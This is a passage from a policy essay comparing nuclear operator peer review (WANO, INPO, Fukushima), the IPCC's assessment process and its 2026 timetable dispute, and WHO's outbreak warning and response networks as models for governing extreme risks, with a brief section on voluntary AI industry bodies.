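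Outages are also only a proxy for whether a meltdown has become less likely. Roughly 100 American reactors ran for three decades after Three Mile Island without another meltdown, a total of about 3,000 reactor-years. If each reactor had a yearly chance *p* of melting down, the chance of no meltdowns over that period would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

| Yearly chance per reactor | Expected accidents among 100 reactors | Chance of none in 3,000 reactor-years |
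|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | One every 10 years | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | One every 30 years | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | One every 100 years | 74% |

The record makes the first row unlikely but is compatible with either of the other two. Extreme risks are rarer still, so a network would have even less chance of using the absence of disasters to prove that its inspections worked.

There was also a close call in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operator discovered that acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO had by then been evaluating plants for more than twenty years, and its teams were supposed to detect the kind of shortfalls in safety culture that it blamed for the damage. It had every American plant study the case.

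### One WANO review, step by step

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 persuaded operators elsewhere that they too could be harmed by an accident at another company's plant. In 1989, 144 companies signed the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which adopted INPO's methods. Every commercial operator in the world now belongs. WANO has its main office in London and works through regional centres. It held its first pilot review at the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992.

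WANO members now have to host a peer review every four years, whereas plants used to request one when they wanted it. WANO sends a team from outside the company, made up largely of people who do similar work at other plants. The team usually divides its work to match the plant's management structure, so a visiting maintenance expert, for example, deals with the local head of maintenance (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003, *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*).

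The reviewers spend most of their effort watching people work, and they write down anything that departs from the plant's own standards or normal industry practice. Suppose one reviewer finds that the hoses for the reactor's emergency cooling pump are locked in a store across the site. Another notices that nobody has tested the pump for a year. A third hears a shift supervisor give the wrong location for the key to the store. Each could be a trivial lapse.

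The team then meets and must reach a consensus on how much each observation matters. It sorts the observations under a few headings. In this example, the three lapses would probably become a single finding that the plant does not keep its emergency equipment ready. The reviewers brief the plant's staff as their thinking develops, so managers can correct a misunderstanding before it reaches the report.

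The report lists strengths and areas for improvement, and WANO keeps it confidential. The company's chief executive also receives a number that ranks the plant's safety against that of other plants worldwide. Two years later, WANO checks what the plant has done in response. The reviewers also take home ideas from the plant, since even a weak plant usually does something well.

Wahlström and colleagues see confidentiality as crucial, because staff will not discuss their problems openly without it. They see a weakness in the fact that WANO's reviewers rely on their own experience and have no explicit model of what makes a plant safe. This lets reviewers notice things that no checklist would include, but it also makes it hard to define what counts as a finding. Wahlström and colleagues add that many staff regard the review as one more burden.

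### How governments review one another

WANO's members are companies, and governments have two procedures of their own that are gentler than WANO's. In 1960 the International Atomic Energy Agency, a body within the United Nations system, gave itself the power to send safety inspectors to some of the projects it assisted. It never sent them uninvited, according to *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (Washington, 1997). When the agency revised the rules in 1976, it replaced the word "inspections" with "safety missions".

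Since 1982 the agency has run missions to nuclear plants at the invitation of governments. A full mission lasts about three weeks, uses a team much like WANO's, and covers eight areas, from management to emergency planning. Governments often publish the results in some form, and Wahlström and colleagues think this makes the reports more diplomatic. The agency also offers missions that examine a country's nuclear regulator, and others on protecting nuclear material from theft.

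The second procedure is peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty that came into force in 1996. Nearly every country with a nuclear power plant has joined. Each government writes a report on how it meets its obligations, and the others read it, send questions and discuss it at a meeting every three years. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (Burns, 2012) notes that the treaty describes those obligations only in general terms and relies on peer review as the incentive to meet them.

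| | WANO review | Agency safety mission | Convention review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Staff of other operators | A team that the agency assembles | Other governments |
| What they examine | Work at a plant | Work at a plant | A written national report |
| What brings it about | Membership, every four years | An invitation | The treaty, every three years |
| Who learns the result | The operator | Often the public | The other governments, and the public through a summary |

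In a 2010 survey by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, 32 parties to the Convention said how effective the review was at improving various features of the national reports.

| Feature of the reports | Very effective | Somewhat effective | Neither | Somewhat ineffective | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full overview of the nuclear programme | 17 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
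| Description and admission of problems | 13 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Detailed account of safety measures | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Greater accuracy | 8 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Evidence of learning since earlier reports | 10 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Enough technical detail to understand specific concerns | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

No party chose "very ineffective" on any question. Thirty of the 32 thought that the review encouraged governments to admit problems, which counts against the common assumption that governments will never criticise themselves in front of others. Technical detail did worst, with a third of the answers neutral or uncertain and a larger share short of "very effective". A visiting engineer gets that kind of detail by inspecting the plant. The survey is weak evidence about safety because the parties were judging a process that they ran themselves, and were rating its effect on documents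 rather than on reactors.

### What Fukushima exposed

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. A tsunami with waves as high as 15 metres then disabled all but one of its backup diesel generators. Three reactors had shut down automatically, but their fuel kept producing heat. Without enough power to pump water, workers lost adequate cooling at one reactor within hours and at the other two within three days, and the fuel in all three was damaged.

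A year before the Fukushima accident, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) told its members that every commercial nuclear plant in the world had been reviewed, which included Fukushima. But WANO reviewed how people ran plants, not how the plants were designed. Engineers build a plant to withstand a defined set of events, called the design basis, and reviewers had no mandate to ask whether the tsunami it assumed was too small. Britain's pandemic planning had a similar fault. Foreign experts could have checked every detail of the influenza plan without asking whether influenza was the right disease to plan for. A network that reviews national preparedness would need permission to question the scenarios as well as the plans.

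An international network exists to pass lessons from one country to another, and events at other members' plants had given warning before the Fukushima disaster. In *Post-Fukushima WANO*, a talk given five months after the disaster, WANO's managing director asked whether the industry should have been better prepared (Felgate, 2011). He listed a flood at the French plant of Blayais in 1999, the tsunami that reached the Madras plant in India in 2004, and an earthquake at another Japanese plant in 2007.

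Felgate was frank about how often it failed to do so. WANO aimed to review every station at least once every six years, but 21 stations had gone longer between reviews, some of them 10 to 13 years. It also expected at least one event report a year from each reactor for others to learn from, but received none from about 30 of the world's roughly 440. Of the most important events in 2010, 62% were directly related to lessons WANO had already made available. Reviewers kept finding the same faults when they returned to a plant. Average performance had stopped improving about five years earlier, and the gap between the best and worst quartiles had not closed.

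The 62% is the strongest evidence among these figures that sharing information is not enough. In those cases, the lesson from another plant's experience was already on file. The figure does not count the accidents that operators avoided by using the files, because accidents that never happen are not reported.

After the Fukushima disaster, written questions from WANO turned up hundreds of faults that years of peer review visits had left in place. Six days after the tsunami, WANO asked every operator to check whether its plants could cope with a long loss of power, a flood or an accident worse than the design basis. Operators responded for all plants except the two at Fukushima. They reported 218 gaps in which equipment needed after an earthquake was not built to survive one, another 151 in which equipment for a severe accident was not properly stored, and 79 in which it was missing or did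 not work. These results count against the distrust of written questions among advocates of inspection, although operators answered in the weeks after a disaster, when they had strong reason to check carefully.

In October 2011 WANO's members unanimously backed a programme of reform. Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) describes the results, which include these:

- WANO reviews each plant every four years instead of every six, with a follow-up after two.
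- Reviewers examine emergency preparedness and the storage of used fuel, which also needs constant cooling.
- Each plant receives a confidential rating, as American plants had for decades.
- A separate team reviews each company's head office every six years.
- Reviewers look at how a plant manages the features that its design relies on for safety.

The last change is limited, because WANO still does not evaluate a plant's design or recommend changes to it. A team today could find that a plant maintains its sea wall badly, but could not tell the owner to build a higher one. Peter Prozesky, who became WANO's chief executive in 2016, told Nuclear Engineering International only that WANO "would have a better chance now" of noticing problems like Fukushima's. He also defended keeping the reports secret, arguing that national regulators enforce minimum standards and that WANO can push operators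 beyond those only if they trust it.

Governments responded by holding an extra meeting of the Convention in August 2012 and calling for more peer review of regulators. Burns thinks the accident showed a need for more vigilance in applying the principles of nuclear safety, not a gap in the principles themselves. Critics could reasonably answer that the system does have a gap, because it depends on vigilance and has no way to compel it.

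### Whether other industries could copy it

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that part of the model can transfer to the companies building the most advanced AI. They draw four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation, two industries in which voluntary bodies have been key to improving safety. They reason that the companies have the expertise to deal with new risks, and that a well-designed industry body can use it without burdening them excessively. Five of their recommendations are for industry bodies and two are for national regulators, so they do not expect companies to manage alone.

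Other researchers share some of this optimism. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that those who study domestic safety rules mostly believe AI regulators can build on what worked in nuclear power. James Ellis, who ran INPO, is more doubtful, and in the subtitle of his talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) he asks why the model can't be replicated. American utilities mostly served separate regions and competed little. They used almost identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. They had been through the same crisis, and a respected leader, Bill Lee of Duke Power, helped make membership compulsory in practice.

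The oil industry tested some of these conditions after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010 caused a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The presidential commission investigating the disaster wanted oil companies to set up their own version of INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* gives the commission's reasons: the whole industry's reputation depends on its worst performers, it needs government permission to drill, and no government agency can match its technical knowledge. The Oil & Gas Journal found the idea intriguing, but warned that companies would legitimately worry about exposing proprietary information to their rivals.

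Banks have less reason than nuclear operators to intervene when a rival takes reckless risks. Taylor and Wolak point out that a country can get its electricity from other sources, so a single nuclear accident could lead it to close every reactor. No country can do without banks, so they have less to fear from public anger than nuclear operators do.

AI companies resemble the oil industry more than the nuclear utilities of 1979, because they compete fiercely and guard their methods. They have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* judges that it has "a very long way to go" before it could compare with INPO. The paper suggests that governments could speed this up by requiring companies to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a jointly owned insurer that would inspect them all.

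The conditions that favoured peer inspection are weakening even in nuclear power. Investor-backed start-ups are now designing many new kinds of reactor and want to protect their designs. INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them so that it can talk to them. It has had little contact with others, many of which are developing very small reactors. INPO is making the same argument to the start-ups that was made in 1979, that a serious accident at any plant would hurt every company in the industry.

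Like nuclear operators, governments that assess extreme risks have a reason to inspect one another, since a pandemic that one country fails to contain will reach the others. They also have fewer commercial secrets than a reactor designer. But no insurer charges a country more for a poor rating, and no licensing body can close a badly prepared ministry. Unless the inspection is an audit that carries penalties, a government that dislikes its reviewers' report can decline the next visit.

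## The case for a standing scientific panel, as on climate

Supporters of a standing scientific panel argue that governments cannot act together against a danger until they accept the same account of it, and that no government will accept an account written by a rival. A panel that all governments own can supply a shared account, and a government will find it harder to dismiss a report it commissioned and approved than to turn inspectors away. The panel also helps countries with few researchers of their own, which otherwise have to trust a richer country's experts.

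Advocates of a standing panel take as their model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988. The IPCC produces scientific assessments, reports in which appointed experts judge what the published evidence on a subject shows, and does no research of its own. Its first assessment, in 1990, gave governments a common understanding from which to begin negotiating a climate convention, according to *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), a paper on how to design a similar body for drug-resistant infections. Governments have since created panels on biodiversity and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

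Because such a panel works from published research, governments can join it without revealing their secret assessments. If a panel had published a range for deaths from a new coronavirus before Covid-19, British officials would have had to explain why their own estimate was so much lower. A panel could do less about threats that researchers cannot safely describe in print, such as ways to make a pathogen more dangerous.

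### How the climate panel writes a report

The procedure, which the IPCC (2013) sets out, begins with a scoping meeting, where experts nominated by governments and other organisations draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to go ahead, and they agree on the scope, schedule and budget. Some governments try to shape the content at this stage. *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the panel, describes how oil-producing countries have objected to terms such as "fossil fuel" to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change.

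Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how to adapt to them, and ways to limit it (mitigation). Governments elect a bureau of scientists for each group, and the bureau picks the authors, who are volunteers. The bureau must seek a range of scientific views and a mix of newcomers and veterans, and each team should normally include at least two people from developing countries.

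The climate panel's authors write a first draft, which outside experts usually have eight weeks to criticise. Experts and governments then review the second draft together. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors take the comments seriously, but the authors have the final say. Afterwards the panel publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can trace how a sentence changed.

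Each working group also writes a Summary for Policymakers. Government representatives approve it line by line in a meeting with authors, who can reject wording that the chapters do not support. The IPCC (2021) argues that this dialogue makes the summary clearer and gives the report its authority. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without negotiating the text. In 2014, they removed charts of emissions by country income group from a summary, but the charts stayed in the underlying report.

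*Politics of approval*, another scholarly chapter, points out that the summary's exact words matter because ministers and negotiators reuse them in speeches and treaty talks. The sessions last for days and commonly end with an all-night meeting. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by a body representing the world's science academies, warned that this favours large delegations and people with stamina. It also noted a difficulty for authors who work for a government and may have to contradict their employer in public, but suggested that governments' political aims might partly cancel out.

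### How the panel expresses uncertainty

A word like "likely" means different things to different readers, so the panel gives it a number. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define seven terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
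| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale for confidence runs from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Confidence is not a probability, so an author might have low confidence in a prediction because only two studies exist, even if both suggest that the event will probably happen.

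In 2007 the panel judged it "very likely", meaning a chance of at least 90%, that greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most (more than half) of the warming since the mid-20th century. The remaining chance, up to 10%, was that the gases had caused half of the warming or less. The panel considered the warming itself beyond doubt. It had used "likely" for a similar statement in 2001, and in 2013 it used "extremely likely", an additional term for a chance of at least 95%. A minister who knew no physics could see from these terms that the evidence was getting stronger.

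The IPCC's likelihood scale is less useful for rare disasters. An event with a chance of 1 in 200 and another with a chance of 1 in a million are both "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is 5,000 times as probable as the second. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer authors to give a numerical range when they have enough information, but authors assessing most extreme risks would not have enough.

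### What makes governments use an assessment

In a Harvard-based project on environmental assessments, David Cash, Ronald Mitchell and colleagues proposed a widely used test of whether an assessment will have influence. Users must find the assessment relevant, credible and legitimate. It is relevant if it answers a question they face and arrives in time for the decision, credible if they believe the science is sound, and legitimate if they think the process was fair, which usually means that people from their own country or profession had a say in it.

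Each user makes this judgement separately, so the same report can persuade one government but not another. The test predicts that even excellent science will have little effect on governments that were shut out of producing it. It also predicts trade-offs between legitimacy, credibility and timeliness. Line-by-line approval makes a summary more legitimate to governments, but scientists may trust it less after watching diplomats negotiate the wording. A long review makes a report more credible but may delay it until after the decision. Nobody has a good way to measure legitimacy in advance, so the test is better at explaining why an assessment failed than at predicting whether one will.

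### The glacier error and the reforms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change lost some credibility over one paragraph in the 938-page report that its second working group published in 2007. The paragraph, in the chapter on Asia, gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 or sooner if the world kept warming at its current rate. That date was far too early, and it came from a report by WWF, a conservation charity, that had not gone through a scientific journal's review.

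Reviewers had warned the authors, as the InterAcademy Council later showed from the review comments the panel had published. One noticed that the draft had the glaciers vanishing in one sentence and shrinking to 100,000 square kilometres in the next. The authors noted that they had "missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University pointed them to research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing, and they replied that they could not get the papers. The review editors did not make them deal with either comment.

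India's government had more success when it called the claim in the draft summary "very drastic" and asked the authors to support it with a reference or delete it. They removed the boxes in question and reworded the text, and the date never reached the Summary for Policymakers. It remained in the chapter, which governments do not negotiate. In this case, a government with a direct interest in the glaciers did more good than the expert review, although critics of line-by-line approval worry about political interference.

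The Asia chapter had also received less scrutiny than some others, with 1,553 comments over the two drafts compared with 2,108 for the chapter on Australia and New Zealand. Across the whole 2007 assessment, authors had to deal with about 90,000 comments, so they could easily miss an important one.

In January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret for "the poor application of well-established IPCC procedures" (IPCC 2010). By then the press was also covering e-mails taken from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and polls in Britain and the United States showed falling confidence in climate science. The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review, and the council appointed a committee of twelve.

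The committee judged the process "successful overall" but found that people often failed to follow the rules. It wanted review editors to use their authority and to pick out the most important comments for authors to answer in detail. It also found that authors had attached "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute. Any panel on extreme risks would be tempted to do the same, because a statement such as "a severe pandemic could disrupt many societies" is certainly true, even though it is no use to a planner.

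The panel adopted many of the recommendations in May 2011. By the IPCC's own account, it set up an executive committee to act between its full meetings, and adopted a protocol for correcting errors and common guidance on uncertainty. It added a conflict-of-interest policy that November and has amended it three times since (IPCC 2024). Other changes were smaller than the reviewers wanted. They had asked for three independent members on the executive committee, including people from outside climate science, but the panel filled it with its office-holders. They had also pointed out that review editors could be independent only if someone not involved in writing the report chose them. Under the 2013 rules, each working group's bureau still picks the editors, and one of them is normally a bureau member.

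### Whether consensus understates extremes

The glacier date exaggerated the danger, but Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists more often understate it, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they may demand more evidence for an alarming prediction than for a mild one. The paper discusses forecasts of ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. It also reports that the panel's physical-science assessments under-predicted at least some key features of global warming.

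Writing by consensus could make this worse. Suppose seven of a chapter's ten authors expect the sea to rise by less than a metre, and the other three think two metres is possible. All ten can sign a statement of the range best supported by the evidence, and the three may accept it to get the chapter finished. In 2007 the panel projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because the panel found too little published research to quantify it. The summary disclosed the omission, but anyone who copied only the range into a flood plan would have missed it.

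Other scientists deny that their field has generally underestimated climate change. When a New York Times article made that claim, Alexis Berg of Harvard replied through Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, that projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. The record on average temperature supports Berg. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 published projections with the warming observed since, and found that 10 matched. The number rose to 14 once they allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions. The panel's 1990 report projected faster warming than occurred.

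These findings are compatible with a narrower version of the least-drama argument, in which scientists understate risks mainly where theory and data are weak. Scientists predicted average temperature well because they understand the physics and have long records to check it against. They did worse on ice sheets, where they had neither. Most extreme risks are also poorly understood and have few records, so the narrower version is the relevant one for a new panel. However, the bias could run the other way in some fields. People who choose to study engineered pandemics, for example, may be more worried about them than other biologists are.

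Mastrandrea and colleagues try to correct for some of this. They warn authors that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay too close to those in the previous report. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. They also encourage authors to describe the tails of a distribution, the improbable outcomes at either end, because an unlikely event can still do enormous damage.

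The sixth assessment, whose volume on physical science came out in 2021, went further. It projected that with very high emissions the sea would probably rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. This "likely" range runs from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, so by the panel's own estimates there was about a one-in-six chance of a larger rise. The panel could not rule out a rise approaching two metres, because the ice sheets were not understood well enough, but it gave this figure low confidence. It treated other low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes in a similar way, including an abrupt collapse of the Atlantic currents that help keep Europe mild.

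An engineer can use the two-metre figure to check whether a sea wall could be raised later, even without knowing how likely that rise is. The sixth assessment therefore shows that a consensus body can report extremes if its rules let it present them separately. The panel took six rounds and more than thirty years to do this. A panel on extreme risks would need such a rule from the start. It could also publish its members' individual estimates beside the agreed text, so that readers could see when a minority was more worried.

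### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Since 2024 the panel's members have been unable to agree on when to publish their next set of reports. Many countries, including small island states, want all three working groups to report in time for the next global stocktake, which ends at a UN summit in late 2028. The stocktake is a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement, and it informs countries' decisions on emissions targets and climate finance. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in wanting the reports on impacts and mitigation published later, according to the *Q&A* (2026) by Carbon Brief, a specialist climate news site.

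At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates narrowed seven possible timetables to four. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists them:

| | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| Option 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Option 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
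| Option 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

All four options would deliver the physical science report by May 2028. Governments disagree about when to publish the reports on climate impacts and responses, which bear more directly on money and fuel. Opponents of a fast schedule argue that the panel chose its authors only in August 2025, and that rushing them to meet a political deadline would politicise the science. Bomzan also notes that the technical phase of the stocktake finishes in June 2028. Even under the fastest options, two of the three reports would miss that phase, although they would be ready for the summit.

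The Addis Ababa meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a decision. Countries also failed to agree on a budget, because some objected that certain budgets favoured a particular timetable. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported that money was already short after the United States withdrew from the panel. Without an agreed budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it had.

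Members met again online in the first week of December and agreed on a partial budget, which the panel's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned that poor connections and time differences would make it hard to take part. In Carbon Brief's second *Q&A* (2026) on the dispute, a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to. The panel announced that it could continue its work. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical-science group, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

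Members postponed the decision on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the schedule before the end of 2026, so by his reckoning at least one will now appear later than that.

The dispute fits Cash, Mitchell and colleagues' test of relevance, credibility and legitimacy. One group of countries wants a relevant report, ready when governments need it. The other says it wants enough time for writing and review to make the report credible and legitimate, though some of its members also export oil and gain from delay. Because the panel decides by consensus, a few governments can hold up all the others. But consensus also gives the reports their authority, so the panel would lose some of its usefulness without it. The Bank for International Settlements, which funds itself from its own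 earnings, is much harder to paralyse.

### What the panel has changed

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change can take most credit for reducing disagreement among governments about the cause of climate change. Government delegates have approved increasingly firm statements that people are warming the climate, and few now dispute this in treaty talks. After the panel's 1990 report, governments gave the job of devising policy responses to treaty negotiators, so the panel describes options without recommending any. That division of work probably helped governments agree, since oil exporters could approve a finding without committing themselves to a policy.

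A few national decisions can also be traced to a particular report. In 2015 governments asked the panel what it would take to limit warming to 1.5°C. It answered in October 2018 that the world's net emissions of carbon dioxide would have to fall to zero around 2050. Within days the British government asked its official climate advisers to reconsider the country's target, and in June 2019 Parliament made net zero by 2050 a legal duty. Island states had already campaigned for the 1.5°C limit for years, but the panel supplied the date that Britain and many other countries adopted.

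Emissions are much weaker evidence for the panel. The world now emits over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990. Governments can agree on the cause of a problem and still disagree over who should pay to fix it. Emissions might have risen faster without the panel, but nobody can observe what would have happened, and cheaper solar power and batteries explain part of any slowdown. The InterAcademy Council credited the assessments with informing policy and raising public awareness, which is a weaker claim than saying they reduced emissions.

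The response to ozone depletion also counts against the claim that governments need an agreed scientific account before they can act. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy ozone, in September 1987, before scientists had established what was causing the hole over Antarctica. They did have earlier assessments of the general threat, but a more important difference from climate was the lower cost of acting, since a few companies made most of the chemicals and substitutes were within reach.

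A panel would therefore help most where governments seriously dispute a danger, and least where they accept it but neglect it, as they mostly do with pandemics. Nuclear war is a harder case. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists to study its effects, including those on climate and food supplies far from the fighting. Three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Russia, voted against it. The panel thus starts with little legitimacy among some of the governments whose decisions matter most, however good its science is.

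## The case for a shared warning and response network, as in health and asteroid defence

Advocates of a shared warning and response network want governments to organise for fast-moving emergencies. An outbreak of a new disease can double in size within days, while the climate panel spends years on an assessment. Advocates also think experts from different countries learn most from one another by handling real alerts together. An epidemiologist who has spent six weeks tracing contacts beside a foreign colleague has a much better idea of whom to ring about a strange test result, and how far to trust the answer, than one who only met that colleague at a conference.

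Real alerts also expose faults that a questionnaire would miss. If a laboratory is slow or a duty officer doesn't pick up the phone, everyone finds out that day. Catastrophic pandemics are too rare to practise on, but smaller outbreaks happen every year, and the same people follow the same procedures for both.

Disease control has the largest network of this kind, which international law supports. The asteroid defence network is much smaller and has so far issued one threat notice.

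### What governments have to report about disease

The International Health Regulations bind 197 parties, including nearly every country. Governments agreed on the current version in 2005 through the World Health Organization (WHO), and it took effect in 2007. It covers any event that could spread disease across borders, including laboratory leaks as well as natural outbreaks.

When national officials hear of a suspicious event, they ask four questions:

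- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. It must always report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus or a new type of human influenza. Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 to notify WHO, so WHO should hear within three days. But the three days start only when the report reaches national officials, so they don't include earlier delays, such as when a nurse mistakes a new disease for malaria.

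WHO can also act on unofficial reports. Its staff use software to scan news and social media, and read services such as ProMED, which circulates reports of unusual outbreaks. Before acting on a rumour, WHO has to ask the government concerned to verify it, and the government has 24 hours to reply. If the government turns down an offer of help, WHO can tell other countries what it knows, so a government that stays silent risks having the news come out anyway.

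WHO gives more protection to information that a government volunteers, normally keeping it from other countries until WHO declares an emergency, confirms international spread or finds that the country cannot contain the disease. The World Association of Nuclear Operators similarly offers power plants confidentiality in return for candour. Delay does more harm in an epidemic, though, because neighbouring countries may need the information the same week.

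WHO's director-general decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that threatens other countries and may need a coordinated response. The director-general consults the affected government and a committee of outside experts, but does not need the government's consent. Declaring an emergency allows the director-general to issue recommendations on matters such as travel and screening. These expire after three months unless renewed, and governments are free to ignore them.

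### How the outbreak network sends people

The Regulations deal mainly with sharing information. To find people to respond to outbreaks, WHO relies on the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which it set up with 60 institutions in 2000. Loi (2025), in *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*, counts over 300 members, including public health agencies, universities, hospitals and laboratories. A steering committee drawn from the partners advises on plans, and a WHO support team runs daily operations. Provan and Kenis would expect a network of this size to have a secretariat.

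A mission begins when a government asks WHO for help or accepts an offer of it. The support team asks the partners for the specialists the country needs. Partners put forward staff, and WHO chooses whom to send. WHO's *Important information on Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) Missions* (2018), a note for volunteers, describes the network as one of institutions, not individuals. An expert's employer usually keeps paying their salary, while WHO pays for travel and living costs. This keeps the network's costs low, but it also means that a hospital short of staff can decline.

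The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) made 3,500 deployments on 160 missions in roughly its first two decades and helped more than 100 countries, according to the US public health agency CDC. That is about eight missions a year, with about 22 deployments each, which is enough for regular practice. But the practice is unevenly spread, since Europe had 112 member institutions in November 2023 and Africa had 35, according to GIC's *GOARN*, a page from Japan's National Center for Global Health and Medicine. These figures measure activity, and nobody knows how many of the outbreaks would have grown without the people deployed.

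Mutual aid depends on other countries having people to spare, a weakness that Covid-19 revealed and that matters for any extreme risk. In 2020 every partner needed its own staff at home, and closed borders made travel difficult. *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network deployments during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes this problem for the western Pacific. By December 2021 the network had 210 experts supporting 41 countries and territories, about five for each, with some working remotely.

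### SARS, Ebola and Covid-19

SARS is the best evidence for the network. People in Guangdong, China, began falling ill in November 2002. The old Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty to report a new pneumonia, and it told WHO little until 11 February 2003. Later that month a sick doctor from Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi who later died of SARS, recognised that the disease was new and raised the alarm.

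WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. Five days later it brought together 11 laboratories, some of them scientific rivals, which compared results by daily conference call. Within a month they had established that a new coronavirus was the cause of SARS. Health workers broke the last known chain of transmission in July, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths. The collaboration helped, but SARS was also easier to contain because patients were most infectious when they were visibly ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them. Covid-19 was much harder to stop because people could spread it before they had symptoms.

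In the West African Ebola epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people, warnings stalled inside WHO. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said in June that it was out of control, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. Experienced staff had said the situation was serious, but senior leaders either did not receive their messages or were not persuaded by them. The panel also found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended.

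The first stages went faster with Covid-19. On 30 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan sent hospitals an urgent notice about an unexplained pneumonia. The notice leaked, and WHO picked up the news the next day from the press and ProMED. It asked China for verification on 1 January and got a reply on 3 January, a day later than the rules allow. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, had sequenced the virus's genome by 5 January and released it on 11 January without official permission. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January.

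Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, chaired the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reported in May 2021. The panel thought the COVID-19 outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020. It partly blamed the International Health Regulations for the delay in declaring one, because they made WHO wait for verification when it should have been able to act on suspicion. It criticised governments more severely for February, which it called a lost month, because most countries waited to see what would happen even though there had been fewer than 100 known cases outside China on 30 January.

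An earlier declaration would therefore have gained about a week, but governments wasted four weeks after the declaration was made. Advocates of a warning network can reply that some Asian countries acted in January, several of them because they had experienced SARS or MERS. In most other countries, the people who received the warning were not used to responding to one.

### New rules, and a new Ebola epidemic

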